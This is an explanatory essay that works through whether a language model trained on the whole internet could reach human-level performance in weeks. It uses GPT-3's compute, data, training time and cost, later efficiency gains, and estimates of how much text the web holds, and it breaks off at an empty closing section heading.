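# Could an AI system trained on the whole internet reach human-level performance in weeks?

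## What the question asks

The question is whether a company could train a large language model on the text of the whole internet for some weeks and get a system that performs at the level of a human being. A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. For any passage, it computes a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. The software around it picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the step to write an answer, a story or a piece of code. Companies make these models by running an automatic procedure, called training, over very large collections of text, most of it from the web. The question arises because the models have become more capable as companies have trained them on more text and with more computation.

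Much of this question is arithmetic. It requires estimates of how much text exists and how much computation it takes to train on it, and a way to predict how good the resulting model would be. But the answer depends on what "the whole internet", "human-level", "weeks" and "trained" mean, and different readings of any one of these terms can change it from yes to no.

### How developers make a language model

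Software first cuts the text into tokens, which can be common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. A token is on average about three quarters of an English word, so a 750-word article comes to roughly 1,000 tokens. The model is a neural network, a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, and these strengths are the model's parameters. They start out random, so the model's first predictions are worthless. Training goes through the text in stretches. At each position, the network computes probabilities for the next token, and the software compares them with the actual next token and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. Nobody gives the network grammar rules or a list of facts. It learns whatever grammar and facts it does because they help it predict the next token.

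The usual score for these predictions is the loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that came next, its loss on that token is −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for a quarter, and about 10 bits for one in a thousand. A lower average loss over a long text means the model predicts it better. Gwern's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes what a model learns as its loss falls, measured per character instead of per token. Random guessing gives a loss of 8 bits. Learning letter frequencies and word spacing lowers it to about 5, learning spelling to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together to just under 3. Near 2, the sentences begin to make sense. After that, the loss hardly falls while the text keeps improving. Gwern estimates that a model that always matches a name with the right pronoun has a loss less than 0.02 bits per character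 lower than one that guesses.

Loss falls regularly enough with model size and the amount of training text that researchers can fit a formula to it, called a scaling law. A fixed amount of computation can go into a larger model or more text, and the compute-optimal split gives the lowest loss. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, networks with many parallel parts that send each token through only a few of them. Their computation depends on the active parameters, those used for each token, which may be a small share of the total. Developers can also train on the same text several times, with each full pass called an epoch, or add synthetic data, which is text that a model has written or rewritten.

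Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Dividing the total FLOP in a training run by the combined speed of the chips, in FLOP per second, gives the time the run takes. Engineers commonly compare chips with Nvidia's H100, which can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, and measure the capacity of a data centre with a mixture of chips in H100-equivalents. No run gets the chips' full speed, because they wait for data and for one another. The share it gets is called its utilisation. At 40 per cent utilisation, one H100 does about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

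All of this describes pre-training, the stage in which the model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. It produces a base model, which continues a text in whatever way the text suggests and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Post-training covers everything after that: training on worked examples, training on people's ratings of answers, and reinforcement learning, in which software rewards outputs that pass a test, such as correct solutions to math problems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, says pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The report adds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, and less from larger models alone.

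### Four terms to fix

"The whole internet" is a loose description of what GPT-3, the model OpenAI announced in May 2020, was trained on. Vicki Boykis wrote in her newsletter, Normcore Tech, that it was "reading the entire internet. Or rather, a processed subportion of it." Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, started with 45 terabytes of compressed text from 2016 to 2019, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept the pages that resembled high-quality reference texts and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens, roughly one-eightieth of the original size. They then added books, Wikipedia and other selected pages. Over 300 billion tokens of training, GPT-3 went through less than half of the filtered crawl, but went through Wikipedia 3.4 times.

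"The whole internet" may mean the open web (every public page a browser can reach), the indexed web (the pages a search engine has catalogued), or the filtered text a developer would actually train on. Training time depends on which is meant. If a cluster of chips needs one week to train on GPT-3's filtered crawl, it would need about 79 weeks at the same speed for the unfiltered crawl, which comes from Common Crawl and is only a sample of the open web.

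"Human-level" is harder to define because it can refer to different kinds of performance. The kind closest to what training does is next-token prediction, where models reached human level years ago. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) compared people and models on the same collection of web text. People did consistently worse than GPT-2-large, a small model even by the standards of 2020, on both first-guess accuracy and perplexity, which is the loss on another scale. By this measure, reaching human level required neither the whole internet nor much computation.

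Gwern had judged otherwise two years earlier, estimating that people scored about 0.7 bits per character and that language models were more than 0.4 bits worse. The human figure is uncertain, though. In 1951 Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next characters of a text and arrived at a range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits. A model at 1.1 bits would be worse than people if the true figure were 0.6 and better if it were 1.3. The later experiment is better evidence, at least for ordinary web text, because it tested people and models on the same passages.

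This matters because Gwern's case for training on text was that nobody can predict writing as well as people do without their knowledge of causes, motives and facts. In the LessWrong discussion *Where is human level on text prediction?*, one participant noted that GPT-3 plainly had not learned to reason as people do, so the argument would be in doubt if GPT-3 already predicted text as well as they did. GPT-2-large does seem to predict text as well as people without reasoning as they do. One explanation is that a model can do well by predicting minor details, such as whether a given writer prefers "that's" to "that is". *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may also store more general knowledge than people, and that a good predictor may still be a poor planner. Under either explanation, a model's matching people at prediction is weak evidence that it matches them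 at anything else.

Other readings of "human-level" are more demanding. A model might have to pass as a person in conversation, match people's exam scores, or do a professional's job. GPT-3 had already met a weaker version of the first standard, since evaluators had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that models can meet the exam standard without meeting the job standard. Leading systems scored over 90 per cent on undergraduate-level examinations in subjects from chemistry to law, but most experts agreed, on evidence from before December 2025, that no system could carry out a project of several days on its own. The standard also has to specify which humans, since a model that beats the average adult at chemistry may still do worse than a chemist.

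How long training takes depends on which stages count as "trained". *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model with 32 billion parameters that took about 56 days from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model, on a cluster of 1,024 H100s. Pre-training, together with some later stages on selected text and long documents, took about 47 of those days, or just under seven weeks. Post-training took about 9 more, for a total of eight weeks. A later version had another 21 days of reinforcement learning on 224 chips, which brings the running time to eleven weeks.

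Post-training accounts for a tiny share of the training text but a larger share of the time. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for the pre-training of the smaller Olmo 3 model and 45 billion, less than 1 per cent of that, for the post-training of the whole family. For *EngGPT2* (2026), another model with a published timetable, post-training used only about 4,000 of 250,000 chip-hours but lasted around 10 days, compared with 23 for the main phase. Chip utilisation stayed well below 10 per cent because the model has to generate text during post-training and the developers often pause to test it. Skipping post-training therefore saves a week or two but very little computation, and it gives up the stage that has produced many recent gains.

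The weeks can be counted from the start of the final run, the single training run that produces the released model, or from when a team begins to gather text and try out designs. Olmo 3's 56 days are counted from the start of training. The choice matters a great deal for GPT-3. Counted from February 2019, when OpenAI published its predecessor, GPT-2, it took fifteen months, and the final run filled only part of that time. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop on GPT-3 where one participant compared work on such models to experiments at a particle accelerator, with separate teams to run experiments, maintain the machines, develop the algorithms and test the result for faults.

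### Where the question came from

People had speculated about machines that learn from all human writing long before 2020, but GPT-3 provided figures they could use in estimates. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of nearly the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The largest model had more than 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2. Its loss stayed close to the trend set by smaller models, and it could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. Several participants in the workshop expected the gains to continue in much larger models.

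Gwern drew the boldest conclusion, the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a network design that can grow, they need only train larger networks on more data with more computation, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to lower the loss. Gwern's example is arithmetic. A small network can store a short table of sums in less space than it needs to represent addition. But the table grows as the data approaches the size of the web, and eventually the procedure for adding takes less room than the answers. Gwern attributed a weaker version of the hypothesis to DeepMind. In that version, computation matters, but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece. *The Scaling Hypothesis* also lists reasons for doubt. For example, passages where reasoning improves prediction might be so rare that training would need more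 text than exists.

In a July 2020 LessWrong post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could already build a transformative system but have not done so because nobody has realised it is possible. Jones estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in computation and perhaps $10 million in labour, while Google, Amazon and Microsoft together spent something like $100 billion a year on research and capital equipment. Jones argued that companies of this size could already afford $1 billion for a system 100 times larger, and expected GPT-3 to prompt such projects at Google, Facebook and similar companies within months. This prediction was about how soon the projects would start, not how long a single training run would take.

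Scaling up GPT-3's computation by a factor of 1,000 also required cheaper computation. The $5 million estimate assumed a price of about $1,000 for a petaFLOPS-day, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a day. Jones calculated that the cheapest hardware of the time could in principle provide a petaFLOPS-day for $25, but suspected that other bottlenecks would keep anyone from reaching that price. At $1,000 per petaFLOPS-day, 1,000 times GPT-3's computation would cost $5 billion, so Jones's figure of $1 billion for such a model assumes computation at a fifth of that price.

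Jones also considered other possible limits. Under the scaling law accepted at the time, the amount of text needed grew with the square root of the computation, so a thousandfold increase in computation would require about 10 trillion tokens. Jones thought that much text would be easy to find, since the world's 130 million books alone would contain more than 10 trillion words. The supply of chips looked more limited. GPT-3 had used chips equal to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, and several companies attempting 100 times as much could exhaust the supply. Linking 500,000 chips in one run might also be a serious problem. Jones claimed not to know enough to judge, but thought researchers could probably design algorithms to get around it, though perhaps not within months. The most awkward point was that researchers expected the scaling law itself to break down at around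 10,000 petaFLOPS-days, less than three times what GPT-3 had used. Gwern replied in the comments that this threshold was very vague and probably much higher.

Jones thought the crux was whether a model 1,000 times larger would be obviously superior to people over a wide range of economic activities. Jones called this plausible but did little to argue for it. The post gives figures for the money and the chips, but none for how much ability the added size would bring.

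The projects did not appear within months. Nine months later, Jones wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". Jones still thought a tenfold increase within 18 months was possible, but considered a hundredfold increase very unlikely. Jones also still believed that companies could afford far larger runs, but had found that convincing the people with the budgets was much harder than expected. By May 2022, when Gwern published *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, several organisations had built their own equivalents of GPT-3, and DeepMind and Google had made scaling a priority. Gwern still predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. The launch of ChatGPT that November proved this wrong, and Google merged its two AI laboratories to build a competitor.

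## GPT-3 as the reference case: compute, time, text and cost

GPT-3 is a good model for learning to estimate training computation because OpenAI published its size, the sources and amount of its text, and the total computation of its training run. Readers can therefore check each step against a real run. They can estimate the computation either from the model's size and the amount of text, or from the chips and how long they ran.

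### Counting operations

The first method is a formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the computation in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which OpenAI used to plan GPT-3.

The 6 is the sum of 2 operations per parameter in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. In the forward pass, the network predicts a token by passing numbers through its layers, with one multiplication and one addition at each parameter. The backward pass starts from the error and does two computations for each layer. The first finds how the loss would change if the layer's parameters changed, which the software needs in order to adjust them. The second finds how the loss would change if the layer's inputs changed, which it needs for the layer before. Each computation takes about as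 much work as the forward pass, according to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, so together they take four operations per parameter. Adjusting the parameters adds very little work because the software does it once per batch, and GPT-3's batches held 3.2 million tokens.

For GPT-3 the formula gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues report 3.14 × 10²³, because the exact parameter count is 174.6 billion. Their figure equals about 3,640 petaFLOPS-days.

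The formula's largest omission is in attention, the part of the network that compares each token with the tokens before it. Some of this work depends on the length of the passage, not on the number of parameters. For the standard design, the formulas in Kaplan and colleagues imply that it adds a fraction n/(12d) to the total, where n is the length of the passage in tokens and d is the number of values the network uses to represent each token. GPT-3 had n = 2,048 and d = 12,288, so the omission is at most 1.4 per cent. The omission grows with n, so a model of the same shape trained on passages of 100,000 tokens would need 68 per cent more computation than the formula gives. In small models d is small, and *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) notes that attention can then take more computation than everything else.

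*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) adds a term for the compute used in the last step of each prediction, when the network scores every token in its vocabulary. For GPT-3, which has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this is roughly a third of 1 per cent of the total. The share is much larger in small models, and ignoring it has distorted scaling laws that researchers fitted to them.

A bigger mistake is to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model in N, which should include only the active ones. Google's Switch Transformer had 1,500 billion parameters, more than eight times as many as GPT-3, but it used only about 0.1 per cent of them for each token, and its training took about a quarter of GPT-3's computation. Another common mistake is to mix two ways of counting operations. Some software counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, while chip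 makers count them as two, so mixing the conventions makes the answer wrong by a factor of two.

### Counting chips and days

The second method does not require the size of the model or the amount of text, so analysts can use it for models whose developers keep both secret:

C = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021), a study by Google and Berkeley researchers of the energy that large models use, gives figures for GPT-3's final training run. By its figures, the run took 14.8 days, or about two weeks, on 10,000 Nvidia V100 chips, each running at 24.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the total is 10,000 × 24.6 × 10¹² × 14.8 × 86,400 = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as the first method gives.

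The agreement is less impressive than it looks. According to a footnote in the same paper, OpenAI measured the chips' speed and power use, the total FLOP and the data centre's overhead. The footnote does not mention the number of chips or days. Someone may have assumed 10,000 chips and divided the known total by their combined speed to get 14.8 days, in which case the figures were bound to match. Brown and colleagues say only that they trained on "part of" a cluster provided by Microsoft. The product, 148,000 chip-days, is more certain than either the number of chips or the number of days. If the run used only 5,000 chips at the same speed, it took about a month.

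T5, Google's 11-billion-parameter model, is a better test. Half of its parameters process the input and half produce the output, so each token passes through only half of them and the multiplier is 3 instead of 6. For a trillion tokens, Brown and colleagues estimate 3.3 × 10²² FLOP. Patterson and colleagues, who had Google's own measurements, report 512 chips running for 20 days and 4.05 × 10²² FLOP, which is 23 per cent more. An error of that size would extend a two-week run to about two and a half weeks.

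Most of the error in the second method comes from utilisation. A V100 can in theory do 125 × 10¹² FLOP per second on the arithmetic that training uses, so GPT-3's chips ran at just under 20 per cent of their peak. Part of the reason is that GPT-3 doesn't fit in one chip's memory. Its parameters take up 700 gigabytes at four bytes each, and a V100 holds 32, so OpenAI had to split the model across many chips, which spend time passing results to one another.

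Someone who did not know the measured speed would have had to guess what share of the chips' peak speed the training used. Epoch AI recommends assuming 30 per cent for large language models, which would give 9.7 days for GPT-3 on 10,000 chips. It also cites Patterson and colleagues for a figure of 25 per cent on GPT-3, although their figures give 20 per cent. *Carbontracker* (2020), which introduced a tool for measuring the energy use of training, assumed full speed and concluded that 310 chips could have trained GPT-3 in 90 days. At the measured speed, they would have needed about 16 months.

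### What GPT-3 read

The 300 billion tokens came from five collections, which Brown and colleagues mixed in proportions of their own choosing.

| Collection | Size (billion tokens) | Share of training | Passes through it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia (English) | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

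WebText2 consists of web pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that scored at least 3. OpenAI used the score as a rough sign that somebody had found the page interesting or useful. The paper describes Books1 and Books2 only as collections of books from the internet. The published figures for WebText2 are slightly inconsistent. 22 per cent of 300 billion tokens is 66 billion, which would be about 3.5 passes, not 2.9.

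Brown and colleagues set the shares to raise the average quality of the training text. WebText2 was less than 4 per cent of the available text but more than a fifth of what GPT-3 trained on. In exchange, they accepted that the model would train on some passages two or three times, with a slight risk of memorising them.

To filter Common Crawl, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish WebText, Wikipedia and books from raw crawl pages. The classifier scored each page from 0 to 1, with higher scores for pages that resembled the chosen texts. OpenAI made the selection partly random because a fixed cut-off would have removed everything unusual. A page with a score of 0.9 had a 42 per cent chance of being kept, compared with 2.6 per cent for a score of 0.5 and 0.2 per cent for a score of 0. Removing near-duplicates reduced the data by about 10 per cent on average.

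GPT-3 did not repeat any text from a collection until it had read the whole collection, so the table also shows that it read about 238 billion different tokens, or some 180 billion words. The text it read from the filtered crawl was about 1/180 of what OpenAI had downloaded from Common Crawl.

### What the run cost

Computing cost is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the price per chip-hour. The best-known estimate for GPT-3 is Li's, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, an overview for the chip-rental company Lambda. Li assumed that a V100 chip runs at 28 × 10¹² FLOP per second, so training GPT-3 on one chip would take 355 years. At $1.50 an hour, the lowest price Li could find, that comes to $4.6 million.

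The assumed speed is close to what OpenAI's chips achieved, partly by luck. It is the chip's theoretical maximum without its tensor cores, the special circuits for the matrix arithmetic that makes up most of training. With the tensor cores, the maximum is over four times higher, but OpenAI's chips achieved only a fifth of that. At the measured speed, training takes 405 chip-years, or 3.55 million chip-hours, and costs $5.3 million at Li's price.

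Higher estimates mostly assume a higher price per chip-hour or count more of the work. An analysis from late 2022 put the final run at $12 million, with a 90 per cent interval from $5 million to $33 million. The $12 million estimate works out to about $3.40 for each of the 3.55 million chip-hours, a little over twice what Li assumed. The price depends on whether a developer owns its chips, rents them under a long contract or rents them by the hour. The 2022 analysis assumed that owning chips costs 70 per cent less than renting them by the hour, so this choice alone can change the estimate by a factor of about three.

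The final run is also only part of a project. Jones's 2020 estimates for computation and labour add up to about $15 million. The 2022 analysis estimated $49 million for computation alone when it included trial runs and failures, four times its figure for the final run. Its interval was wide, from $15 million to $130 million. Developers seldom publish what their experiments cost, so there is little evidence for any particular multiple. Patterson and colleagues mention one project where the experiments took about as much computation as the final training, which would make the multiple about two.

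Electricity is a small part of the total cost. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $130,000, less than 3 per cent of the lowest estimate of the total.

The training run seems to have been expensive even for OpenAI. Brown and colleagues had tried to remove from the training text any passages that also appeared in the tests they planned to give the model, but a bug left some in. They decided that retraining would cost too much and analysed the effect of the overlap instead.

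By 2022 GPT-3 was much cheaper to copy. In May of that year Meta published OPT-175B, a model of the same size built to replicate it. The 2022 analysis estimated that OPT-175B cost $1.7 million for its final training run and $6 million for all its computation, about a seventh and an eighth of the figures for GPT-3. Better chips account for most of the difference. Meta used Nvidia's A100, which has two and a half times the peak speed of a V100 and more than twice the memory, so a model can be split across fewer chips. The analysis also estimated that OPT-175B took 11 people 78 days, compared with 25 people and 92 days for GPT-3.

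Experience can reduce the cost of training. According to the same analysis, a leading laboratory could have matched GPT-3 in 2022 with about $2 million of computation, including experiments. A team of four with two years' combined experience of training large models would have needed about $10 million, because it would have used its chips less efficiently and wasted more training runs. These figures rest on a simple model and a few cases, and the analyst was only 70 per cent confident that they were roughly right.

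### What the same performance costs now

Repeating GPT-3's training run would now be quick. At 40 per cent utilisation it would take about 9,100 H100-days, or nine days on the 1,024 chips that trained Olmo 3. With 10,000 H100s it would take 22 hours. Magic, an American company that trains models for programming, prices half of GPT-3's computation at about $0.5 million on GB200s, a newer Nvidia product. At that rate the whole run would cost about $1 million, compared with Li's figure of $4.6 million in 2020.

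Developers can now match GPT-3's performance with less computation than the original run used. Algorithmic progress is a fall in the computation needed to reach a given level of performance, usually defined as a given loss. It comes from better network designs, training methods or data, and excludes gains from better chips.

One such improvement is to train a smaller model on more text, because GPT-3 was too large for the amount of text it trained on. Under the compute-optimal split that DeepMind published in 2022, a model with about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.17 trillion tokens should reach the same loss. That takes 6 × 15 billion × 1.17 trillion = 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute, and would cost about $330,000 at Magic's price.

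*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated overall progress by fitting a scaling law to many models from different years, with a term for improvement over time. It found that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved roughly every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. If that rate had held from GPT-3's announcement in May 2020 to September 2026, the computation needed would have halved nine and a half times, a factor of about 720. A single H100 could then reach GPT-3's loss in twelve days, for about $1,400.

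There is good reason to distrust this figure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress may come from growth in computation rather than a steady supply of new ideas. Some improvements save a larger share of the computation in larger runs, so the measured saving grows with developers' computing budgets, even if nobody invents anything new. Those budgets grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year for notable models. The paper's experiments, extrapolated to larger scales, suggest that two changes could explain most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. The first was the move from the LSTM, an older network design, to the transformer, which GPT-3 and nearly all its successors use. The second was the compute-optimal split.

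If this is right, the eight-month rate applies when developers keep moving to larger runs, and can't be used to estimate how fast the compute needed for a fixed level such as GPT-3's falls. GPT-3 was already a transformer, so of the two large changes only the better split was still to come, and that reduces the compute needed by a factor of three, not 720. But the evidence is partly extrapolated and doesn't cover improvements after 2023.

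The rate also depends on the level of performance chosen, so a published rate means little without that level. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimated that the computation needed to recognise objects in photographs halved every 7.7 months for a model that gets 60 per cent of images right. For 88 per cent, near the best result of the time, it halved every 0.67 months, more than ten times as fast. The paper also found that better algorithms help more when computation is scarce than when data is.

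Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (8 September 2026) reports matching the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download, with about one-fiftieth of the computation. That is about half of what GPT-3's training took, or between four and five days on 1,024 H100s. Magic then trained a model with ten times as much computation, for about $4 million, and reports that it predicts text better than any base model available for download. The company attributes the savings to tens of changes in the network's design, the training method and the selection of data. It also found that many changes that improve tiny models do not improve large ones, which fits the argument that savings depend on scale.

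The claim is the company's own, and it rests on prediction loss. Magic measured the loss on private computer code, recent research papers and worked solutions to math problems, all of which it had kept out of its training data. It measured in bits per byte so that it could compare models with different tokens. It then fitted a scaling law to its own models and used it to estimate how much computation its method would need to match each competitor. An outside company, Fireworks, checked the competitors' scores, but the post doesn't mention an outside check of Magic's.

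The factor of fifty is also sensitive to small errors. On private code, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.202 bits per byte. Magic's model matched that score with roughly half of GPT-3's computation, and scored 0.194 with ten times that amount. If DeepSeek's true score were 0.200, a change of 1 per cent, Magic would need about 1.8 times the computation to match it, and the saving on code would drop from a factor of 48 to about 27. Such errors are plausible, since Magic found faults in some of the software it used to score the other companies' models.

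The saving varies with the kind of text too. Compared with DeepSeek V4 Pro, it ranges from a factor of 21 on mathematics papers to 127 on the worked solutions. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, wrote those solutions, so that score partly reflects how well Magic's model predicts another model's writing. Magic also chose its data for programming and AI research. It gives low priority to local news, sport and facts about well-known people, and its method does worse on such subjects. The phrase "trained on the whole internet" suggests a model that has to know a little about everything, and such a model would probably not get the full saving.

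GPT-3's performance would be cheap to reach even if the saving were much smaller than Magic claims. The better balance between model size and amount of text cuts the cost of the final run to about $330,000. Other improvements since 2020 probably bring it well below that, though $1,400 is hard to believe. A company could therefore reach GPT-3's level in days, on a far smaller cluster than OpenAI used. But GPT-3 was trained on only a tiny part of the web, and training on all of it would take far more computation. How much more depends on how much text the web contains.

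## How much text there is to train on

GPT-3 was trained on about 238 billion tokens, not counting repeats. Nobody has a complete copy of the web, so researchers estimate how many tokens it holds by multiplying the estimated number of pages by the average amount of text on a page. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, published a detailed estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024). The revised version estimates the sizes of Common Crawl, the indexed web and the whole web, and how much of the indexed web is worth training on.

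### Pages, bytes and tokens

For the indexed web, the calculation is:

tokens = number of pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

The number of pages is the hardest part to estimate. Villalobos and colleagues used Google's index as a stand-in for the indexed web and estimated its size from word frequencies. Suppose a word occurs on one page in 1,000 in a large sample of web text, and Google reports 250 million results for it. If the word is equally common in Google's index, the index holds about 250 billion pages. They repeated this for 100 words, from very common to rare, and got a median of 250 billion pages, with a 95 per cent interval from 100 billion to 1,200 billion.

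An earlier study using the same method on data from 2006 to 2015 found only tens of billions. Villalobos and colleagues attribute most of the gap to the source of the result counts, since Google's interface for programmers reports about twice as many results as its website for the same search. However, a factor of two doesn't explain the whole gap. Shepard's 2024 article *Google's index size revealed*, which they cite, gives 400 billion documents, well inside their interval.

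The other two quantities are easier to measure. The average page in Common Crawl had about 6,100 bytes of plain text in 2013 and 8,200 in 2021. The estimate uses 7,000, or roughly 1,300 English words. The complete page is 10 to 20 times larger because it includes layout code and scripts. A token is about 4 bytes, with a range from 2 to 5 because tokenizers cut Chinese and mathematics into shorter pieces than English prose.

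The central values give about 440 trillion tokens (250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4). The published figure is 510 trillion because it comes from a simulation that drew each quantity from its range. The 95 per cent interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion, a factor of 16, mostly because the number of pages is uncertain.

The same calculation works for Common Crawl, the collection behind most open training sets. Its archive has more than 250 billion pages, but these include repeat visits to the same addresses. It covers only 75 billion different addresses, less than a third of the number of pages in Google's index. At that size, it holds about 130 trillion tokens (75 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4).

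Both Google and Common Crawl may over-represent English. About 45 per cent of Common Crawl's pages are in English, whereas one observatory of languages on the internet put the share for the whole web at 20 per cent in 2023. If the observatory is right, the indexed web could be up to 2.25 times larger than the estimate. Growth since 2024 would change the estimate less. The size of Google's index has shown no clear trend over a decade, perhaps because between 2 and 16 per cent of links stop working each year, or because Google drops less valuable pages as it adds others. Villalobos and colleagues assume growth of 0 to 10 per cent a year, which would raise the estimate from 510 trillion to at most about 620 trillion by 2026.

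### Text that search engines do not reach

Much of what people write online never appears in a search engine. To include it, Villalobos and colleagues estimated from user statistics for the large platforms that people uploaded between 180 trillion and 500 trillion tokens in 2024. They assumed that the average user had always written the same amount, scaled the figure by the number of internet users in each year, and added up the years to get an estimate of 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web.

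They also estimated how much text is behind logins, in the deep web, by extrapolating from single platforms. Facebook's users had written about 100 trillion tokens over ten years, and Facebook receives 3.6 per cent of web traffic. If text is proportional to traffic, all such platforms together hold about 3,000 trillion tokens. The same calculation gives 1,370 trillion from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit. The geometric mean of the four estimates is 760 trillion, which they expect to be right only to within a factor of ten. The spread suggests that this margin is reasonable, since the highest estimate is about 20 times the lowest.

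| Stock | Central estimate (trillion tokens) | Interval | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 | Pages its crawler has not visited, and text behind logins |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 | Most social media, private messages, and pages that search engines do not list |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 | Machine-written text, and the content of images and video |
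| Effective stock of the indexed web | about 400 | 100–1,000 | Low-quality text, but it counts repeated reading as extra text |

The first three stocks have 95 per cent intervals. The last has a 90 per cent interval, taken from Epoch AI's summary of the paper, which gives a central estimate of 300 trillion tokens.

Private messages would add a lot of text. In 2020, Meta's messaging apps carried 100 billion messages a day, and messages in a sample from WhatsApp averaged 5.66 words. Villalobos and colleagues convert this to 4.5 tokens per message and get 165 trillion tokens a year. This conversion is backwards, because a word averages more than one token. At their own rate of 0.8 words per token, 5.66 words make about 7 tokens, and the yearly total is nearer 260 trillion. Email might add 625 trillion tokens a year, if a tenth of it is unique and the average message has 50 words. That is more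 than their figure for all yearly uploads, so the 3,100 trillion cannot include email.

To compare images and video with text, the authors count an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens, a compromise between estimates of 3 and several hundred. They arrive at 300 trillion tokens for ten years of photographs and 1,350 trillion for video, but the video figure does not follow from their stated inputs. People upload about a trillion seconds of video to YouTube each year, or roughly 280 trillion tokens over ten years at 30 tokens a second. YouTube accounts for 7 per cent of internet traffic, so all video would come to about 4,000 trillion tokens. But most of the useful information may be in the speech, which has at most 5 tokens a second, and counting only speech would bring the total below 700 trillion.

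Printed books that nobody has put online are also missing, but they would add little. Jones estimates that all the world's books contain 10 trillion words, which is only about 13 trillion tokens.

No developer can collect all this. Competing companies own Facebook, X and the messaging services, and each controls only its own users' text. Training on private messages would violate users' privacy and probably lead to lawsuits. Newspapers and journals keep many articles behind paywalls, and some apps have no public pages for a crawler to visit. A company that said it had trained on the whole internet would therefore mean, at most, a large part of the indexed web.

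### What filters remove

Developers do not want all of the indexed web either. Much of it is advertising, lists of products, error messages and copies of other pages. Developers usually extract the plain text from each page, then remove duplicates and pages that fail simple tests, such as having enough complete sentences. Many then score the remaining pages with a classifier, as OpenAI did for GPT-3.

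There is no agreed measure of quality. In practice, Villalobos and colleagues count one dataset as better than another of similar size if a model trained on it performs better. They cite an experiment by Marion and colleagues on part of Common Crawl. Ordinary filters first reduced the raw text to 20 per cent of its size. The experimenters then ranked the remaining text by how well a language model predicted it and removed varying amounts. Removing half, which left 10 per cent of the original, gave the best result. Adding the discarded half back seemed to bring no benefit over repeating the half they kept.

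RefinedWeb, a dataset for training the open Falcon models, gives a similar rate. It has 5 trillion tokens extracted from Common Crawl, about 4 per cent of the 130 trillion there. But RefinedWeb is in English, which makes up less than half of Common Crawl, so the retention rate for English is about 9 per cent. The comparison is rough because Common Crawl has grown since the extraction. Models trained on RefinedWeb did better than models trained on hand-picked collections.

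Strict filters can discard useful knowledge, because a badly written page may be the only one that records some fact. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes one remedy. The developers trained a second classifier, on Wikipedia entries and examples labelled by a language model, to find pages with useful knowledge among those of medium or low quality. A better filter can therefore get more usable text from existing pages.

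Villalobos and colleagues judge that developers can use between 10 and 40 per cent of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance. They make no separate deduction for copies of the same text at different addresses, so if the index has many of these, the estimate is too high. Because a model also learns something from a second or third pass through the same text, they multiply the amount of text by three to five. With 20 per cent for quality and a factor of four for repetition, 510 trillion becomes about 400 trillion.

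Only about 100 trillion of the 400 trillion tokens in the effective stock are different tokens of good text. The other 300 trillion represent the value of training on that text again. By the authors' figures, ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would take more than a year to produce 100 trillion tokens.

### What developers have used

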